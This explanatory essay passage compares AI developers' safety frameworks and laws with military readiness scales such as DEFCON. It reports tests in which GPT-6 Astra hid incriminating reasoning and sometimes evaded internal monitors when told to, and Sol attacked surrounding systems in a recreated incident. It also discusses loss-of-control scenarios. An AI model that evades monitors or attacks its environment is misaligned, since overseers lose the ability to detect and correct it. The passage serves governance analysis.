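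OpenAI released Astra two days later. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had encrypted saved copies of the model and now required it to pass alignment tests before employees could use it. OpenAI also extended automatic monitoring for unauthorized behaviour to all customer use in which the model operates tools. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. At first, OpenAI allowed only a small group of testers to use Astra for advanced security work.

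OpenAI disclosed a weakness in the safeguards. Some of the monitoring depends on reading the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. Astra was better than Sol at controlling this text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the company's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded. In tests without such instructions, it behaved better than Sol. In one that recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none.

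It is unclear how closely OpenAI followed its framework. The April 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI paused work that fell short of its new controls and delayed parts of Astra's development, but continued some smaller-scale work. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before announcing the Critical rating. That is consistent with the framework if OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards by then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter safeguards for internal use, but outsiders cannot check the order of events from the public record.

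They can check the hacking ability more easily. OpenAI also rated a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both models had taken over its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. Nobody had planted a way in. However, the institute switched off the models' safeguards and used no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results support the rating of what the models can do, but the institute did not test the protections that customers encounter.

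### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had reached its threshold for AI research. The threshold can be met in two ways, and Anthropic used the one based on the pace of progress. This way requires that the company "observe or expect" AI abilities to improve at double the normal rate, and that automation plausibly account for a large part of the increase.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, which is a bigger change than it may sound. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes the methods three times as efficient:

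$$3\times3=9\qquad\text{(normal year)}\qquad\qquad 9\times9=81\qquad\text{(doubled rate)}$$

The total improvement has to rise from ninefold to about 81-fold. Doubling each researcher's productivity might not achieve this, because twice the work does not always produce twice the progress.

The rule became stricter in July 2026. Anthropic now has to compare the pace of progress with both the pace it would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without that help. The threshold would not be met if AI were doing a great deal of the work but other sources of progress ran out and the overall pace stayed the same. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which it has found difficult to define.

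Within months, Anthropic was close to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that compares the documents, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. In the policy's example, that would be about 76-fold progress instead of 81-fold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July.

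On 10 November Anthropic told investors, in a filing quoted by Zinner, that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns only that model, while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. Acting on a forecast also makes sense here, because faster progress appears in test results only after the research behind it is over. Anthropic has admitted that it noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards.

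Forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. METR had extensive access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, so readers know those conclusions but only some of the reasons for them.

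Anthropic could not declare ASL-4, because version 3.0 of its policy had dropped fixed levels for future abilities. Under the policy, it plans ambitious security research, tests of its models' behaviour, and a central record of all critical development work, which AI will search for threats. It also wanted a better way to find holes in its safeguards than its public reward scheme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists that goal as complete on 6 October, a month before the determination. If the company redacts important parts of a risk report on models past this threshold, it must now have an outsider review the full version.

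The threshold does not by itself require a pause. Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called the company's new steps voluntary and said that stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable. Holding back releases limits what customers can misuse, but it does less about the danger that the research threshold was written for, which arises inside the company.

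### How outside researchers score the policies

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the published policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so much of the shortfall was in practices that no company had adopted.

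Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, specified the abilities at which they would pause development, or searched systematically for unknown dangers. The lack of pause criteria matters most for a scale of safeguards, because a developer that has not said when it would pause can always respond to the next threshold by adding precautions and continuing development.

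METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is more descriptive. It compares the policies' wording on subjects such as capability thresholds, accountability, the security of model weights and conditions for halting work, but does not grade them. The comparison shows that the policies share a basic design, and it quotes enough of the text to show how differently companies word the same promise.

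A low score does not prove that a company is careless, because the researchers graded documents, and a developer may do more than it writes down or less than it promises. Scores also depend on the criteria chosen. A nuclear plant's risk limits, for example, draw on decades of accident data that AI developers lack. Both studies came out before Anthropic's version 3.0, so their results for Anthropic describe a policy that has since been replaced.

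### What the law now requires

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require large developers to have a safety framework but let them decide most of its contents. None of these laws lists the abilities that must trigger particular safeguards.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, choose safeguards, protect model weights and manage the dangers of using models internally. They must review the framework every year and publish their reasons for any important change within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are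 in immediate danger.

The company must also follow what it has published, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This gives a voluntary promise some legal force. It may also encourage companies to promise less, since a vague commitment is harder to break.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with amendments that made it similar to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

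The European Union's AI Act has a wider reach. It requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from their most powerful general-purpose models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

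A code of practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it must define risk tiers by measurable features, such as a model's abilities, and include at least one tier that their models have not reached. They must estimate when their models will reach that tier and explain which safeguards will then be needed. If the remaining risk is unacceptable by their own criteria, they must not put the model on the market. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, while Meta refused.

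Anthropic handles these legal duties in separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The compliance framework is therefore the better starting point for learning what a regulator could enforce, although most public discussion is about the Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei has proposed going further, with a federal law that would require audits and outside evaluators inside companies and set speed limits on AI that improves itself.

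## How far the military model fits AI safeguards

The main advantage of a posture scale is that the response is agreed in advance. An AI developer could use such a response when tests suggest that a new model can do something dangerous. But a military can lower its readiness level when a crisis ends, whereas a model's dangerous knowledge of biology would remain. The company that decides whether to raise the level also has to pay for the stricter safeguards.

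### Features that carry over

The part of the military model that transfers most easily to AI safeguards is writing the measures down in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the writing of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, described the general form of developers' policies as "if-then commitments", which require certain safeguards if a model has a certain capability. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument that such commitments let people prepare without first agreeing whether the danger is imminent. Similarly, commanders can follow a DEFCON order even if they disagree about an enemy's intentions. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, makes a similar case for ready-made crisis protocols, which international organisations could use without waiting for states to agree.

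A prepared package of measures can fit an emergency badly, as DEFCON 3 did in 2001. Anthropic had a smaller version of this problem with its tests, and in 2024 it stopped specifying them in advance because predefined tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious. The military's force protection rules partly address the problem by letting commanders add individual measures to a condition and letting someone with the authority waive others in writing. An AI developer could allow the same changes and publish the waivers.

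AI developers each use their own terms, roughly as American military commands did before 1959. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares the developers' scales in a table. xAI sets its thresholds by scores on public tests of dangerous abilities. Another company sorts its models into "low risk" and "risk identified", and a third uses numbered levels up to 4.

A common label would help a government quickly find out how well several companies were protecting their models. Companies with the same label could still have different protections, just as DEFCON 3 required different things of different commands. RAND's security levels are the closest existing equivalent because they describe how strong an attacker any company's defences must stop. Google DeepMind already uses them, and Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 across the industry for models past two of its four thresholds.

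Anthropic, like the military, names the people who decide, but it gives them more control over the rules. A base commander cannot rewrite the list of Bravo measures, whereas Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can propose changes to the policy they apply, subject to the board's approval. It would be less clear who was in charge in an emergency that spread beyond one company. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) urged the American government to settle which agency would do what and to choose in advance the triggers for its plans.

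The military practice of acting before proof also suits AI safeguards, within limits. Anthropic acted this way with Claude Opus 4, much as Gates raised readiness in 1960 without any sign of an attack. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions that together justify responding before harm is confirmed: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the result. The theft of a dangerous model's weights could easily meet all three, because whatever the thief does next happens on other computers. Health authorities already work this way with smallpox, since a country must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case.

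The more harm a measure would do if the alarm were false, the more proof it should need. Extra screening that proves unnecessary annoys some customers, and engineers can remove it, but a mistaken shutdown of a power grid could kill people.

Developers seem to have done less about drills. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for ways round its safeguards, but version 3.4 of its policy does not require staff to rehearse what they would do if the safeguards failed, such as withdrawing a model from customers in the middle of the night. In a RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers write escalation protocols and practise them regularly. RAND has also run its own exercises, and *Infinite Potential* is its after-action report on one scenario, a robot insurgency. Drills reveal small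 failures, such as an out-of-date telephone number, that are hard to see in a written plan.

The force protection system also separates the threat rating, which analysts set, from the posture, which commanders order. Anthropic gave capability thresholds and safeguards different names in 2024, but it still judges both itself. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, compare three ways of assigning models to levels that govern who may use them. The same choice arises for safeguards. Developers can assign levels quickly, but without independent checks. Regulators have more authority but are slower and set coarser thresholds. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body that certifies levels against published tests.

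METR and the UK AI Security Institute already do some of this work, but neither can issue a rating that a developer must consider. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports partly match the military model. A reviewer cannot have a financial interest in the company, sees nearly everything that Anthropic can legally show, and may criticise it in public. But the review starts only after executives have approved the report, whereas a base commander has the threat rating before choosing a condition.

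### Where the situations differ

DEFCON levels respond to temporary situations. The alert over Brezhnev's letter lasted a few days, but a model that can help someone make a pathogen will still be able to do so next year. An AI safeguard level is therefore more like a building code than an alarm. Zhang and colleagues also use this comparison, writing that they care more about fire-resistant buildings than about fire escapes.

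Some AI dangers are temporary, however. A newly discovered way around the filters works only until engineers block it, and the break-in at Hugging Face was an emergency in the ordinary sense. A developer could keep a lasting safeguard level for each model and a separate alert condition for incidents. Force protection is a better pattern for this than DEFCON because it combines a baseline that can last for years with temporary local increases.

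An alert condition would still miss harms that have no clear beginning or end. According to Gomez and colleagues, OpenAI reported in 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single conversation would set off an alarm, and an alarm based on the total would never switch off, much like the American terrorism alert with its permanent yellow.

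Gomez and colleagues suggest a method used by banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. The trigger is therefore an abnormal change in the rate of harm. For this to work across the AI industry, companies would have to agree on what to count, and OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure related but different things.

The largest difference is who bears the consequences of a mistake. An officer who lowers a force protection condition risks being blamed for any attack that follows, which encourages caution. An AI developer has the opposite incentive, because a higher level costs money and may let a rival overtake it. According to GovAI, Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because the old version discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause.

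OpenAI acted against the incentive when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, since the rating meant restrictions on its own staff. But the framework may deserve little of the credit. If *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) is right, the precautions depended on what OpenAI's leaders chose to do.

One reply is to move the decision outside the company. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. Until that happens, a company could copy the one-way rule in force protection by letting any of several officers raise a level but allowing only the board to lower it.

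The company could still delete the rule. Critics raised this problem in the online discussion of Karnofsky's post about the new policy, *responsible scaling policy v3*. One argued that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied to another critic that a completely new kind of risk management was always likely to change dramatically. Both points can be right, and together they are a good reason to put at least the authority to lower a level into law or a contract.

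Commanders also keep control of the forces and weapons they send out, except for missiles after launch. A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw them, monitor their use or update their safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing. Raising the safeguard level of such a model after release would achieve almost nothing, so the developer has to set the level before publication.

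Commands have lowered the DEFCON many times, but developers have had very little practice at lowering safeguards. They could still have reason to do so if, for example, better tests showed that a model was less able than it seemed, or software makers fixed the flaws that a hacking model might exploit. The clearest rule in version 3.4 for ending a delay has little to do with such evidence. If Anthropic holds back a model because the company is far ahead of its competitors, the delay ends when Anthropic can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. A stand-down rule is worth writing even if a company seldom uses it, because people may hesitate to raise a level that they expect never to come down.

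Guards know how to search a van, but protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is still beyond any developer. But the military also improvised some of its equipment during the Cuban alert, and a hastily redirected radar gave a false warning of attack. Untried AI safeguards could fail in similar ways.

A developer that lacks a safeguard can still restrict the model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Apollo Research, 2025) argues that methods based on measuring capabilities are not yet mature enough to support systematic governance. It proposes limiting where people use an AI system, which tools the system has and what the system may do without asking. Developers can impose these limits now, so a safeguard level could include them as requirements until better protection exists, much as Charlie cuts flying to essential missions.

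### Proposals for AI readiness and emergency levels

The most literal borrowing from DEFCON is an online proposal for an "AI Development Readiness Condition". It would use DEFCON's numbers, from 5 for the early stages of AI to 1 for imminent threats, but the scale mainly rates danger and progress. The proposal mentions "targeted safety measures" without assigning any to a particular level, so a developer would not know what to do if the level went from 4 to 3. It also gives nobody the authority to change the level.

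*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) comes much closer to a posture scale, though it doesn't use DEFCON's numbers. It covers AI systems that operate outside anyone's control and would be extremely costly to bring back under control. It sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure people would have to restrict or shut down. If a system actively resists, officials move up the classes deliberately, with more senior people authorizing each step. They hold each step until they have verified that the threat is over. Gruetzemacher borrows this ladder from nuclear strategy, but uses it more to keep the response proportionate than to send signals.

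Accidents in which many AI systems interact too fast for people to follow get automatic circuit breakers instead, like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge. These are quick to reset, and if a breaker fails, the systems should disconnect. For the highest class, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, Gruetzemacher generally rejects automatic triggers because a false alarm would be so damaging.

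The proposal deliberately leaves out how anyone would detect or verify a loss of control. This is a serious gap because NORAD's false alarms show how hard it can be to tell an attack from a fault with only minutes to decide. Somani and colleagues also found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a solution to the trigger problem for models already in public use. Before release, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. Any later event that weakened a claim in the argument would count as an incident. If the developer had claimed that its model could not help an amateur break into computers, and an amateur then used it to do so, the developer would have to report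 this even if nobody lost anything. The scheme depends on specific claims, so a regulator would have to reject vague ones.

Zhang and colleagues fit developers' policies into China's emergency system, whose four phases are preparation, early warning, response and recovery. The phases follow one another in time, so moving from one to the next does not mean readiness has risen. The policies belong mainly in the first two phases, where developers test their models and add safeguards as the models reach thresholds. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make both the tests and the policies compulsory.

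China also has a voluntary scheme with distinct steps, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Crossing a "yellow line" means a developer should add protection and oversight before proceeding, and crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on further development or release.

| Proposal | Who acts | Level or trigger | What they would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Development Readiness Condition | Not specified | 5 to 1 | Unspecified safety measures |
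| Gruetzemacher | Developers | Class 0 | Monitor more closely; isolate or switch off systems within one data centre |
| | Public authorities | Class 1 | Shut down computing clusters; cut or divide networks |
| | The most senior political leaders | Class 2 | Shut down power and production |
| Somani and colleagues | Developers and governments | No levels; shared criteria for detecting loss of control | Developers practise escalation and prepare containment; governments consider compulsory reporting |
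| Zhang and colleagues | Developers, under Chinese regulators | Capability thresholds, then an actual emergency | Add safeguards at each threshold; in an emergency, restrict access and report |
| Ortega | Developers and a government agency | Any event that weakens the national security case | Developer reports within 24 hours; agency coordinates containment and can require fixes |
| Gomez and colleagues | Governments and companies in several countries | Escalate, alert or discard | Coordinate a response, share information or do nothing internationally |

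Among the groups in the table, only Gomez and colleagues tried their scheme on a set of documented cases. They applied its eight criteria to ten incidents and variations on them, and rated five of the ten "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". The scheme handled sudden, severe incidents well, including a state-sponsored cyberattack. It had more trouble with sexual deepfakes and psychological harm, which reached the threshold only when assessors counted many small cases together. This was a desk exercise done in hindsight, so it tested the logic of the criteria but not whether anyone would decide in time.

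The proposals give less attention to how organisations would interpret one another's actions. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) suggests that developers and others exchange their if-then plans in advance, including how they would reach a decision. The United States and Canada made a similar arrangement in 1959, agreeing how to consult before raising NORAD's readiness. Exchanging plans might also have helped in 1983, when Perroots had to guess what the Soviet alert meant.

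### The case for risk reports over levels

For future models, Anthropic and Karnofsky now favour a method in which the developer estimates the risk from its models as a whole, publishes its reasoning and explains whether the benefits justify going ahead. Anthropic had already written in 2025 that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model may be strong in biology and weak at sabotage, so a single level would misstate its risk in one of those areas. Anthropic's point about careless rivals also applies, since strict levels at one company do little to reduce the total risk from all developers.

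Honesty is another part of the case. If a policy requires a pause when risk is too high, a company that wants to continue has a reason to call the risk acceptable. A risk report lets the company say that the risk is high and that it is continuing anyway. GovAI's analysts disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably, partly for this reason. They thought it was better for Anthropic to drop the pledge openly than to keep one it would not follow, or to use an escape clause that rewarded it for arguing that its models added little risk.

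Karnofsky wrote in the online discussion that if-then commitments were always supposed to work mainly through government policy. GovAI quotes him as thinking sufficient regulation unlikely, which leaves publicity as the main source of pressure.

Publicity may create little pressure. GovAI expects a report admitting to unacceptable risk to draw less reaction than a pause would, and notes that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work. METR's policy director, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually without ever crossing a clear threshold that would force a decision.

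A risk estimate also has to be compared with a limit. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that governments have not agreed how much risk from AI is tolerable, and that the public should have a say in setting the limit. Even with a limit, the estimate might be too uncertain to use. Barrett and colleagues' estimates of the yearly risk of accidental nuclear war ranged from far below 1 per cent to well above it, so they could not show whether a 1 per cent limit had been met.

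Anthropic's objections are strongest against levels meant to specify safeguards for abilities nobody has seen yet. They are weaker against levels for existing safeguards, and Anthropic has kept ASL-3 for that purpose. A risk report can serve the same purpose as the threat and vulnerability assessments a base commander reads before choosing a condition. Somebody still has to turn the report's conclusion into instructions, and setting a level is a quick way to do that.

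### A safeguard level written as an order

The table below rewrites ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons as a readiness order. The numbers are invented for illustration, and no developer has adopted the order. The last column compares it with version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy.

| Line | Illustrative order | In the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Testers can no longer rule out that a model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make and use a weapon capable of catastrophe | Partly filled. The policy describes the ability, but not which tests decide the matter or what to do when they are inconclusive |
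| Authority | The Responsible Scaling Officer or a named deputy may raise the level alone; only the board may lower it | Partly filled. The officer and the chief executive decide; raising a level is no easier than lowering it |
| Measures | Classifiers screen all general use; only vetted users get exemptions; two people must approve access to the weights | Filled, though Anthropic may change the details if protection stays at least as strong |
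| Deadline | Restrict access to the weights within 24 hours; finish all measures within 30 days; no public release before then | Blank for a newly triggered model |
| Check | An outside team tries to defeat the safeguards before release and every three months afterwards | Partly filled. Anthropic runs tests and rewards outsiders who find holes; the yearly outside review covers procedure only |
| Stand-down | The board may lower the level after two independent teams find the model below the threshold, and must publish its reasons | Blank |

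Suppose testers report on a Monday morning that they can't rule out that a model still in development has reached the threshold. The officer raises the level by lunchtime, without waiting for the chief executive to return from a trip. By Tuesday most employees have lost access to the weights. In the third week an outside team gets past the classifiers, so the company delays the release while engineers repair them, even if the sales department has promised customers an earlier date. A year later a long laboratory trial suggests that the model gives beginners little practical help. The board asks a second team to check the result before it considers lowering the level.

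The deadline is the most useful of the missing lines. Anthropic has time limits for some paperwork, such as publishing an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, but none for putting safeguards in place. OpenAI and Google DeepMind require certain steps before release. This protects the public from a model that is not ready, but it sets no date for protecting the copy inside the company. OpenAI's Critical level comes closer to a deadline because it requires safeguards during development.

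A deadline could also do harm if it encouraged engineers to switch on unfinished safeguards. The order therefore holds back the release until the safeguards pass their test, so a missed deadline delays the release and does not excuse weaker protection. The old pledge to pause had the same purpose. Without this requirement, staff would have to decide on the last day whether a safeguard was nearly good enough.

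The format would suit Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research much less well. The planned measures there include ambitious security research and better ways of finding holes in the company's own safeguards. An order can require people to start that work and can limit what models do in the meantime, but it can't guarantee a discovery within 30 days.
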